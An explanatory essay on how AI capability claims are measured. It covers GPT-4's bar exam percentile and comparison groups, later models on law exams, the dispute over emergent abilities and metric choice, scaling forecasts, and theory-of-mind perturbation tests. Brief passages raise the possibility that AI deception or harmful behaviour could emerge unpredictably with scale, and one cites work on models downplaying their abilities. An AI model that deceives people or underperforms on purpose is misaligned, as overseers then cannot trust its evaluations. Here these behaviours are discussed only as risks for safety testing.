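Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official process, and they published GPT-4's answers so that readers could judge for themselves. They argue that grading errors are unlikely to have changed the overall conclusion. They are right about the pass, because GPT-4 scored 28 points above the usual pass mark and only very large grading errors would reverse that result. The percentile is much more sensitive to grading errors. Martínez calculates that a writing score nine points lower would drop GPT-4's written rank among first-time examinees from the 42nd percentile to the 24th.

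### The original authors' reply

Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile despite the criticism and called it conservative, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They said they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have left later law students less well prepared.

The point about essays is hard to reconcile with the footnote, which refers to a combined score. If they did count only multiple choice, leaving out the essays helped GPT-4, because it did worse on them. The claim would also be narrower, and fairly good, since GPT-4 scored at the 86th percentile of July examinees on the multiple-choice part.

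Weaker cohorts would raise GPT-4's rank, but probably not by much. TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* (2026) reports that the average July multiple-choice score fell from 142.4 in 2025 to 140.7 in 2026. A drop of that size would raise the percentile of a score like GPT-4's by roughly three points, whereas switching from February to July examinees lowers it by 22.

Neither reason justifies using the February group. The authors did promise to clear up the confusion in the final version of the paper. Its abstract reports that GPT-4 passed and gives the score, but not a percentile.

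### Choosing the group

Judging whether GPT-4 could pass requires only the pass mark, not a comparison group. First-time examinees are the right group for comparing it with new law graduates, because including repeaters counts some people twice and lowers the standard. Comparing it with all July examinees shows how it would rank at a typical main sitting. February examinees don't seem to be the best comparison for any question about AI.

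People usually take "top 10%" as a comparison with lawyers, and Forbes encouraged that reading with the headline "GPT-4 Beats 90% of Lawyers Trying to Pass the Bar". Martínez told Live Science, in *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, that the most accurate comparison for that purpose is with people who passed. They are the best group available, but they still represent practicing lawyers poorly. Martínez points out that examinees gain nothing by scoring above the pass mark, so many of them presumably stop studying once they feel safe, which would make GPT-4 rank higher against them. But examinees have also just spent months preparing, and a lawyer ten years into practice might well do worse.

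### How later models do

The leading models now score well above GPT-4 on multiple choice. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered between 88.5% and 93.5% of 200 bar questions correctly. Descrybe sells a rival product, so it is unlikely to have inflated these scores.

AI grades on written law exams rose similarly, but the rise may then have paused. Professors at the University of Maryland graded AI answers to their own final exams on the same curve as their students' work. GPT-4-turbo, an older model, had earned grades from D to B+. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 earned three A+s on eight exams and nothing below a B. It got one of its lowest grades because its training data predated a Supreme Court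 decision that overturned a central case in administrative law, and another because the professors had left out part of the exam's instructions.

A year later they tested GPT-5.5, which earned two A+s and nothing below a B+. TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) reports their verdict that these results were "far short of superhuman" and arguably worse than o3's. They also warn that eight exams may be too few to tell. The grading scale is also a problem because a curve ranks the model against that year's class and stops at A+. A model far better than the best student would get the same grade as one that only matched that student. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the plateau needs testing again.

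Results from other countries vary with the exam and with the age of the model:

- **India.** In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the average of past top scorers on all four objective exams. On three written papers, all five graders gave it a lower total than the human answers, but the gap ranged from 9 points to 50, so even the size of a human lead depends on who does the grading.
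- **Taiwan.** *TW-LegalBench* (2026) reports that five models reached the pass mark for the bar exam and none reached it for the exam for judges and prosecutors. AI models did the grading.
- **Japan.** In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), experts gave AI essays an average of 25.6 out of 100. The models were o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, all of them old by 2026.

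The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination is also replacing the exam that GPT-4 took. In July 2026, 2,640 people in ten jurisdictions sat the first edition, according to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026). Any percentile for an AI system on the new exam will have to be based on a new reference group, not the old charts.

### What an exam score says about legal work

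Even a perfect comparison with lawyers would only compare exam performance. Barros, Moore and Barros-King, in *Rethinking Generative AI's Performance on the Bar Exam* (2025), gave GPT-4 many of the original bar questions and confirmed that it did fairly well, but it did poorly on an essay exam from a first-year property course. They think this is because the bar questions contain more help. Bar questions tend to indicate which area of law is involved, whereas a client describes what happened and the lawyer has to work out which legal problem it raises.

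In one example from Barros and colleagues, Beth sells land to Carl with a deed that reserves a driveway across it for Abe, a neighbor. In most states, a seller can keep such a right for herself but can't create one for a third person in this way. When asked to discuss the legal issues, GPT-4 listed general factors in driveway disputes but didn't mention this rule. When the prompt named the rule, GPT-4 explained it quite well but misapplied it, concluding that Abe's right was valid. These tests were run in August 2024. A year later, GPT-5 did well in preliminary tests on some of the tasks GPT-4 had failed, so the weakness may not have lasted long.

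Law professors are a much stronger comparison group than any set of bar examinees. In Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026), professors at US law schools read answers to students' questions without knowing who had written them. They preferred the AI's answers to their colleagues' 75% of the time and flagged the AI's answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often. The blind reading also fixes a fault in the original bar exam study. But the professors judged explanations for students, while a lawyer's work also involves finding documents, checking sources and drafting over many steps.

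Scores on short legal questions can be a bad guide to how well a model does legal work. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, tested five small models on legal reasoning questions and on the Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark, in which a model carries out legal tasks as an agent. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored highest of the five on legal reasoning, at 71.9%, and lowest on the agent tasks, at 34.2%. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 35B scored lowest on reasoning, at 64.7%, but 69.5% on the agent tasks. Chen and colleagues work for Thomson Reuters, which entered two models of its own, but neither is part of the reversal between Gemma and Qwen.

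## Checking the scoring rule: emergent abilities

GPT-4's bar exam answers ranked at four different percentiles against four comparison groups. Changing the metric can alter a result just as much, even when the model's outputs stay the same. The best-known case is the dispute over emergent abilities, which began in 2022 with a claim about what happens as language models get bigger.

### The claim and why it worried people

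Developers scale up a model by giving it more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), more training text and more computation. As they do, its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, falls along a smooth curve that they can forecast quite well.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) pointed out that scores on particular tasks often don't improve smoothly as models get larger. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On their charts, the score stays near chance over a huge range of model sizes and then climbs steeply.

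One example was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so until they reached 68 billion. Another example was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion to 280 billion did far better.

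Failure at one model size could also mislead experts. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, and its developers suggested that its architecture might be the cause. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM later beat chance without the architectural change they had proposed.

Wei and colleagues warned that risks such as deception and harmful content could emerge in the same way. If they were right, a safety team could test a small model thoroughly, find nothing, and learn very little about the next one. If the jumps instead came from how researchers scored the tests, a better metric might reveal warning signs.

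The 2022 paper did not claim that an ability always appears at the same model size. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA and GPT-3 did not, although both had more than twice as many parameters. Better training data may explain the difference, though nobody has isolated the cause.

### How a metric can produce a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that a steadily improving model can appear to gain an ability suddenly if the metric gives no credit for partly correct answers.

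Suppose that a correct answer is L tokens long, and that the model gets each token right with probability p. If the tokens are independent of one another, the chance of getting the whole answer right is p multiplied by itself L times:

accuracy ≈ p^L

The average number of wrong tokens is:

expected errors = L(1 − p)

For an answer of five tokens, the two metrics give the following results.

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Answers entirely right | Wrong tokens per answer |
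|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

Raising p from 0.50 to 0.80 adds about 30 points of exact-match accuracy and removes 1.5 errors. The next increase, to 0.95, is half as large and removes half as many errors, but it adds roughly 45 points of accuracy. Equal gains in p remove equal numbers of errors, but they raise exact-match accuracy more when p is already high. The effect is stronger for longer answers.

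The probability p equals e^(−loss), so the three rows correspond to losses of about 0.69, 0.22 and 0.05. If the loss falls smoothly as models grow, p rises smoothly, and the values in the accuracy column can rise sharply without any sudden change in the model.

Token errors aren't independent, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge. A model that fails to carry a digit may well get the next digit wrong too. The formula is a rough model, and its usefulness depends on whether real scores follow it.

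Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in scores even when the answer is a single letter. The usual metric gives one point only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. On a question with two options, a model that raises the correct option's probability from 0.30 to 0.45 still scores zero, and a further rise to 0.55 earns the full point. The Brier score, which in this case is the squared gap between that probability and 1, improves steadily, falling from 0.49 to 0.30 to 0.20. A theory of mind test that requires every part of a task to be right is also all-or-nothing.

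### How a small test turns a low score into zero

A test of 100 questions can't show a success rate between zero and 1%. A model with p = 0.3 should get about 0.24% of five-token answers right, so on such a test it will score exactly zero 78% of the time, even though it has some ability. On 1,000 questions, the chance of a zero drops to about 9%. Even when measured correctly, 0.24% looks like zero on a chart that runs from zero to 100%.

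Having few models to test makes the problem worse. In March 2023 OpenAI offered the public four sizes of GPT-3, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. A steep but continuous rise between those two sizes would look like a leap, because there was no model in between to test.

### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo first retested GPT-3's arithmetic. They had the four models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, then scored the same outputs in two ways. With exact matching, the longer answers showed the familiar jump. With a metric that counts how many tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with size. This comparison is the best evidence in the paper, because only the scoring changed. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above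 chance on exact matching, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^L predicts.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo then turned to the BIG-Bench test suite. The cases that Wei had labeled by hand as emergent involved only 4 of the suite's 39 preferred metrics, and exact matching and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92% of them. Schaeffer and his colleagues argue that this figure doesn't just reflect how common those two metrics are, because BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways and the jumps in performance did not appear under the other metrics. They also used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice grading, and the jumps disappeared.

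Some jumps on BIG-Bench could also appear by chance. The benchmark has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. The paper puts the number of combinations at around a million, although its own figures multiply to about 88,000. Searching either number of combinations should turn up a few striking charts by chance.

For its third test, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tried to create jumps in image models, where there were no known reports of emergence. One kind of network compresses photographs and rebuilds them, and its average error fell smoothly as the network grew. The paper then defined "reconstruction ability" as the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff, and the same networks seemed to acquire it suddenly. Requiring a network to classify several handwritten characters correctly in a row produced a similar result. These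 experiments prove that the choice of metric can create an apparent jump, but they can't show that it created any particular jump in a language model.

### Exact answers are often what people want

Wei and colleagues had raised this objection in 2022. They warned that exact matching might make gradual gains look like emergence, but called this "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the answer has no intermediate steps. The two-option example above is a partial answer to this argument, since multiple-choice grading also has a threshold.

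Wei gave a fuller reply in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argued that if someone asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23, only 38 is useful. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit doesn't help test whether the model can add, and any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. Wei agreed that a smooth metric would be very significant if researchers could use it to predict exact-match scores, but he had seen no substantial evidence that they could. On six BIG-Bench tasks, his own team had found that loss improved in small models while exact-match scores stayed flat, but the team could not use this to predict the scale at which those scores would start to rise.

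Some jumps also remained when the metric changed. When models converted text from the phonetic alphabet, their loss still had a large kink. On another task, several metrics that give partial credit rose sharply at the same model size as exact matching did. Wei also pointed to tasks on which scores fall over several model sizes before rising sharply. The formula p^L cannot explain this pattern, because it always rises when p does.

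*Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak on the blog Windows on Theory, compares the dispute to an athlete learning to clear a one-meter hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises quickly from almost zero to almost 100%. Both measurements are accurate. Barak argues that many real tasks are like the hurdle because every step in a series has to succeed, and people often don't know what the steps are until somebody has solved the task.

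This is the strongest reply, because it accepts the mathematics. Suppose that a task has 100 steps and one failed step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 0.6% of its attempts. At 99% it completes 37%, and at 99.9% it completes 90%. No researcher's choice of metric creates that curve, since the person who needs the job done faces it too. (A system that can notice and repair its own mistakes would do better than these figures.)

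### Jumps that remain under smooth metrics

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had to work with models that other people had trained. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 of their own on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. These models had between 300 million and 32 billion parameters. They compared each model's scores with its loss instead of its size, and found that models with the same loss performed about equally well regardless of size.

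On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and the GSM8K math word problems in English and Chinese. On these, models of every size stayed at chance (about 25% on MMLU, whose questions have four options) until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to improve.

Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics. The probability that the models gave to the correct option also stayed at chance until the loss reached the same threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved before that point, but it got no better than 0.75, which is what a guesser would score by giving each of the four options a 25% chance. The models were probably becoming less confident in wrong answers. A continuous metric can therefore improve while the ability being studied does not.

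The loss threshold of 2.2 depends on the training text and how it is split into tokens, because both affect loss. MMLU scores also jump when a model learns to handle the multiple-choice format, so part of the threshold may reflect learning to pick an option instead of learning history or law. GSM8K doesn't have that problem, but Du and colleagues scored it only by exact match.

Their result is still a serious challenge to the idea that a continuous metric always removes the jump. It also suggests a way to forecast jumps. Developers can predict loss, so if they knew the loss threshold for a task, they could estimate how big a model would have to be to cross it. But Du and colleagues found their threshold by looking at models that had already crossed it, which limits its use for forecasting.

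### Luck in training

Every training run starts from random numbers, which software generates from a number called a seed. Scaling charts usually show one run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised February 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues asked what would happen with hundreds of runs at each size.

Researchers trained 200 copies of a small model at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the copies fell into two groups, one that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one that hadn't. A chart of one run per size jumps where a successful run follows an unsuccessful one. With different random seeds, the same series of sizes can show a steady rise. The share of successful copies increased gradually with size.

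The two groups stayed separate when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token in the answer. They found the same division in a real language model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. They reset part of the model at random 80 times and retrained each copy on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored close to zero because they couldn't produce a valid choice, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. All 80 copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter version did about as well as guessing or better.

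Both sides were partly right. A single model can acquire an ability abruptly, while the probability that a model acquires it changes slowly with size. The addition experiment did show one sudden change with size, because no copy succeeded below a certain size, but most copies at that size still failed. Whether the largest models behave like this is unknown, because nobody can afford to train a frontier model 200 times.

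In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for the cause of emergent abilities. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. They studied ten training runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. On a simple repetition task, all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller models never learned to copy the right token. Larger models also tended to learn the task earlier in training.

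When a model did learn it, the probability of the right token rose sharply between one saved version and the next, just as useful attention patterns appeared. Baherwani and colleagues copied these patterns into the version saved just before the change, which gave it most of the ability. The jump is therefore hard to dismiss as a product of scoring, at least for small models and very simple tasks.

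### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) came out a year after the "mirage" paper, with the same three authors and six others. It follows multiple-choice scores through each stage of their calculation, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

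The calculation starts with the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles, this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of the questions. The next step divides it by the total probability of all the options offered, after which only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Converting the results to right and wrong answers weakened the relationship further.

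Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four choices. If it divides the remaining 0.6 equally among the others, each gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. A forecaster who knows only that the correct option will get 0.4 can't tell which will happen. These differences don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another may or may not change the answer.

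The 2023 paper used the Brier score to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. The 2024 paper, by the same researchers who had argued for smooth metrics, found that the Brier score does not restore predictability, because it also depends on how much probability the model assigns to the wrong options. A smooth curve can therefore still be a poor guide to performance at larger scales.

### Forecasting an ability before training

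More recent work has tried to predict large models' scores from those of small ones, with mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. The others jumped, fell, fluctuated or showed no trend. The trend could also depend on the set-up. For example, scores on a commonsense quiz followed a clean curve in one group's experiments but rose and fell in another's. Lourie, Hu and Cho counted a task as predictable only if its scores closely fit one simple type of curve, so a more flexible method might predict more of the tasks.

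One such method trains a neural network to make the forecast. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports an average error of 1.99% across 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for standard S-shaped curves. That average is reassuring about ordinary tasks, but it could hide a large error on the one task where performance jumps.

Another response is to measure tiny success rates directly. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method called PassUntil, in which the tester keeps sampling answers until one is right. This makes the chance of solving a problem predictable from small models and fixes the false zeros described earlier, but it takes a huge amount of compute when a model succeeds once in a million attempts.

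The most promising attempt so far, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues' *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), gives small models part of a worked solution before they answer. The hint is either the opening of the solution or the whole solution with random words hidden. In one family of models, scores on GSM8K stayed near zero until training used about 10^22 arithmetic operations. With half the words of the solution visible, a model trained with about a thousandth of that computation scored above 7%. The researchers then fitted one curve to the scores for all model sizes and amounts of help, and used it to predict how a large model would score with no help.

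This reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3 across several model families and three benchmarks. The improvement was large where the small models had scored almost nothing. A standard curve fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models predicted that the largest model would score nearly 100% on a set of contest mathematics problems. The largest model scored 12%, and the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

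For the family tested on GSM8K, van Adrichem and colleagues also tried a stronger kind of hint, in which another model with access to the solution influences each token. Using models with at most a thousandth of the largest model's computation, they predicted its score of 25.9% to within 3 points. The standard method's prediction was 13 points too low. Their accuracy depended on training several copies for most model sizes. With one copy per size, the average error of the hinted forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2, as one would expect if Zhao and colleagues are right about luck.

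In these tests, the researchers predicted results they had held back, not the performance of models that nobody had trained yet. The largest model in the GSM8K experiment used only about a third of the computation that went into GPT-3. The method needs a verified solution to every problem, which will be harder to supply as the problems get harder. Van Adrichem and colleagues recommend trying the method on safety tests but have not yet done so.

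A forecast based on pretraining compute can also miss the effects of later training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that later training can change scores substantially, so two models pretrained with the same amount of compute may perform very differently.

### What "mirage" established

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed that some well-known jumps in ability resulted from the choice of metric and the size of the test. Anyone who reports a jump should now rescore the same outputs with a continuous metric, and test the small models on enough questions, before offering a deeper explanation.

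"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" did not show that every jump is an illusion. Its limitations section says that nothing in the paper should be taken to mean that large language models "cannot display emergent abilities". As with "Sparks of AGI", the title is more memorable than the limitations section. The abstract also states the result more broadly, as evidence that emergent abilities disappear with different metrics or better statistics.

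The 92% figure is the share of labeled cases that involved one of two metrics, but it is easy to misread as the share that vanished after rescoring. Even Zhao and colleagues cite the paper as showing that 8% of the tasks with the sharpest jumps "remain emergent", which the paper never tested.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, found that people also use "emergent" for anything a model picks up without explicit training, whether or not the ability arrives suddenly. Someone who reports that a harmful behavior "emerged" may therefore not be making any claim about predictability.

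Smooth improvement can still bring surprises, and assuming otherwise is the most damaging misreading for safety. Suppose a developer predicts that its next model will get each step of a 100-step task right 99% of the time, and is accurate to within half a percentage point. Even with such an excellent forecast of the underlying score, the model's chance of completing the task could be anywhere from 22% to 61%. The developer would also need to know in advance how many steps the task has and what success rate would make the model dangerous. Until forecasts have proved accurate on dangerous tasks, developers will have to test each larger model directly.

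## Checking with altered questions: theory of mind

A perturbation test changes a question slightly, without changing the scoring, to see whether the model still succeeds. The check on emergent abilities instead rescored answers the model had already given. Perturbation tests of language models are best known for their use on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want and believe. An AI assistant needs some of this ability to be useful, and a system that deceived people would need it too.

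### The false-belief task

A false-belief task tests whether someone can predict what a mistaken person will say or do. In an example from *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), a bag contains popcorn and no chocolate, but its label reads "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label without looking inside.

The model then has to complete two sentences in separate sessions. In the first, Sam opens the bag and sees that it is full of ____, and the correct word is "popcorn". In the second, she phones a friend to say that she has found a bag full of ____, and the correct word is "chocolate". A model that tracks only what is really in the bag will get the second sentence wrong.

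The other standard story involves a moved object. John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is out, Mark moves the cat to a box. When John comes home, he should look for the cat in the basket, because that is where he left it.

### The first claim and the transparent bag

In February 2023, Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, posted the first version of "Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models." He argued that text is full of characters who hold different beliefs, so a model that learns to predict text might acquire theory of mind without being designed to.

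*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) tested the version of GPT-3.5 that Kosinski had found comparable to nine-year-old children, using stories changed so that the character should no longer be mistaken. In one version, the bag is transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn. Asked what Sam believes is in the bag, GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%. It also favored "chocolate" when Sam couldn't read (98%), when a friend she trusted had told her to ignore the label (97%), and when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself (87%). In the cat story, it gave a 99% probability that Mark, who had moved the cat, thought it was still in the basket.

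Ullman argues that failures like these should count for more than the average score. Suppose a machine answers a hundred questions such as 5 × 5 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score is about 99%, but it has probably memorized some answers rather than learned to multiply.

He also discovered by accident that an extra space changed which answer GPT-3.5 favored. He had told the model that Sam is delighted to have found the transparent bag and asked what she loves eating, a less direct way of asking what she thinks is in it. An early version of his paper reported that the model got this wrong too, but he later found that he had typed two spaces instead of one before a sentence. With one space the model favored the correct answer, "popcorn", and with two it favored "chocolate". An extra space doesn't make the question harder for a reader, so this is better evidence of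 fragility than the transparent bag, though it is only one example from an old model.

### Kosinski's stricter test

Another weakness of the first set of stories was that the character was mistaken in every one, so a model could pass by assuming that people are always wrong. Kosinski revised the test twice in 2023, after comments from reviewers, and added three control stories to each task. In the controls for the popcorn story, Sam opens the bag and looks inside before reading the label, or the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains and she believes him. Kosinski also wrote reversed versions of all four stories, with popcorn and chocolate swapped.

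Each task had eight stories with two sentences to finish in each, and a model passed only if it got all 16 right. Someone guessing between two possible answers each time would pass about once in 65,000 attempts. There were 40 tasks, half with labeled containers and half with moved objects. GPT-4 passed 75% of them, which Kosinski compares to the performance of six-year-olds. The two GPT-3.5 models passed 20%.

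Scores were higher before Kosinski added the last controls. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* cites the earlier figures of 90% for GPT-4 and 35% for GPT-3.5. After each revision, Kosinski wrote in his change log that performance had dropped but "the results and the conclusions remain the same". This is fair for GPT-4 but much harder to accept for GPT-3.5, on which he based the original claim. But as with emergent abilities, all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the gap between the models. If the 16 answers were independent, the final pass rates would correspond to about 90% of answers right for GPT-3.5 and 98% for GPT-4.

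In February 2024 Kosinski gave the paper its plainer title, and it appeared that October in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The journal abstract still raises the possibility that the ability emerged spontaneously, but calls it a "ToM-like ability" where the preprint called it "ToM". Dolan (2025) covered the journal version for the website PsyPost under the headline *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability*, which presents Kosinski's possibility as a discovery.

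### A larger test of GPT-4

Ullman had tested GPT-3.5 on a handful of stories. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024) applied his alterations to all of Kosinski's original stories where they would fit, which gave 183 test items. They also tested GPT-4. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle hints from its owner.

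GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the original moved-object stories but 0% when the containers were transparent. It also scored 0% when the cat sat on the basket and the box instead of inside them, where John would see it as soon as he looked. On the labeled-container stories, its score fell to 18.8% when the containers were transparent.

These scores are too low to come from guessing, since choosing at random between two options would be right about half the time. GPT-4 was consistently giving the answer that would have been correct in the usual story. An older model, davinci-002, scored 66.7% on the transparent moved-object stories and 71.4% on the ones with "on". Later models got better at the standard story but worse at recognizing exceptions to it.

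Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models relied on shallow shortcuts, and they suggest two reasons why these might develop. People seldom write that somebody saw an object and therefore knew where it was, so stories about mistaken beliefs may be over-represented in the training data. Developers also train chatbots to be cooperative, which may lead the chatbots to treat every detail in the prompt as relevant, including a misleading label that Sam has no reason to trust.

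Shapira and colleagues also admit that the transparent container requires some knowledge of physics, which a blind baby would presumably lack too. They therefore point to another comparison, in which GPT-4 scored 87% on Kosinski's moved-object stories but only 52% on a set that repeated or left out information, even after they removed the harder questions about what one character thinks another believes. A lack of physics knowledge can't explain that drop, although the two sets also differ in style.

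### Finding the step that fails

A low score on the transparent container has several possible explanations. The model might not know what "transparent" implies, might not infer that Anna looks at the container, or might not connect looking with knowing. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2025) tested these explanations by making one inference explicit at a time.

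In one story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to choose what she loves eating. The test has 14 stories with 20 sampled answers to each, so every percentage below is based on 280 answers.

| Change to the transparent-container story | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 20% |
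| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| Anna looks at the container after reading the label | 40% |
| Anna looks and recognizes what is inside | 90% |
| Anna looks and recognizes what the label says | 27% |
| Anna looks and visualizes what is inside | 56% |

Saying explicitly that the container was see-through made no difference, so a poor grasp of the word "transparent" probably did not cause the errors. Stating that Anna looked at the container helped, but GPT-4 still did worse than chance. It got most of the answers right only when the story stated that she recognized the contents.

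The last two rows are controls. The successful version is longer than the original, and the extra words between the misleading label and the answer might by themselves weaken the label's influence. The version in which Anna recognizes what the label says is about as long, but GPT-4 scored only 27% on it, so the added length explains very little of the rise.

The successful version also mentions Anna's mind, which might prompt the model to consider her point of view. The version where she visualizes what is inside also mentions her mind and draws attention to the contents, but it doesn't say that she knows what they are. GPT-4 scored 56% on that version, up from 20%, so part of the improvement probably comes from shifting attention away from the label. The remaining 34 points depend on Anna recognizing the contents.

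Pi and colleagues designed these two controls after seeing the first results. They could run them only on GPT-4 because OpenAI had withdrawn the version of GPT-3.5 they had used. In the earlier tests, GPT-3.5 scored only 54% even when Anna recognized the contents, so it was presumably missing other steps too.

These results make simple memorization a poor explanation for GPT-4's success, because the version it got right is no closer to Kosinski's stories than the version it got wrong. The results also fit his control stories. When Sam opened the bag and looked inside before reading the label, GPT-4 answered correctly 88.5% of the time. It could use the fact that a character had looked inside, but often failed to infer it from the description of the container.

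This is only limited support for GPT-4. Anna's recognizing the ice cream is a fact about her mind, so the added sentence gives the model part of what it was supposed to infer. Pi and colleagues point out that somebody with a robust theory of mind would know that a person who looks at ice cream through clear plastic recognizes it. They conclude that GPT-4 was doing something more sophisticated than pattern matching but less robust than what people do.

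### Some alterations also catch people

Ullman called his changes trivial, assuming that anyone with a theory of mind would cope with them. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. Their main study compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with people on a set of established tests, and both people and models were close to perfect on ordinary false-belief stories.

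The check on alterations came out of peer review. One reviewer complained that the new stories followed the old formula too closely and offered a counterexample, published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. In the story, Anna leaves Beth her purse, which has concert tickets in the side pocket. Beth thinks about taking the tickets out but moves them only after Anna has come back. GPT-4 still answered that Anna would look in the side pocket. The reviewer guessed that the story would also mislead developmental psychologists who had seen too many of these tasks and were skimming.

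Strachan and colleagues then gave Ullman's four moved-object alterations to the models and 757 people, about 50 for each story. People passed when Mark, who moved the object, had told John about the move, and when the question was about Mark. They failed when the containers were transparent and when "on" replaced "in". Like the models, they tended to answer that John would look where he had left the object.

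People passed the alterations in which the character already knows the truth before returning, but failed those in which the reader has to work out that the character sees the object on walking in. The wording may also have contributed to these failures. In the transparent version of the cat story, printed in the supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), John enters the room but nothing indicates that he looks around. The next sentence states that he doesn't know what happened while he was away, so it is debatable whether a reader who expects him to go to the old hiding place has made a mistake. However, people also failed the "on" version, which is clearer because John does look around the room.

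This undermines Shapira and colleagues' proposed rule that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task doesn't have theory of mind in general. By that standard, many of the people in the study don't have it either. People and models still differ, because the GPT models also failed when Mark had told John about the move, a case people handled well.

The result also doesn't cover every alteration. Pi and colleagues cite it as evidence that people struggle with the transparent labeled container, but Strachan and colleagues gave people only moved-object stories. It would be surprising if many people thought Sam was wrong about a bag she had filled herself.

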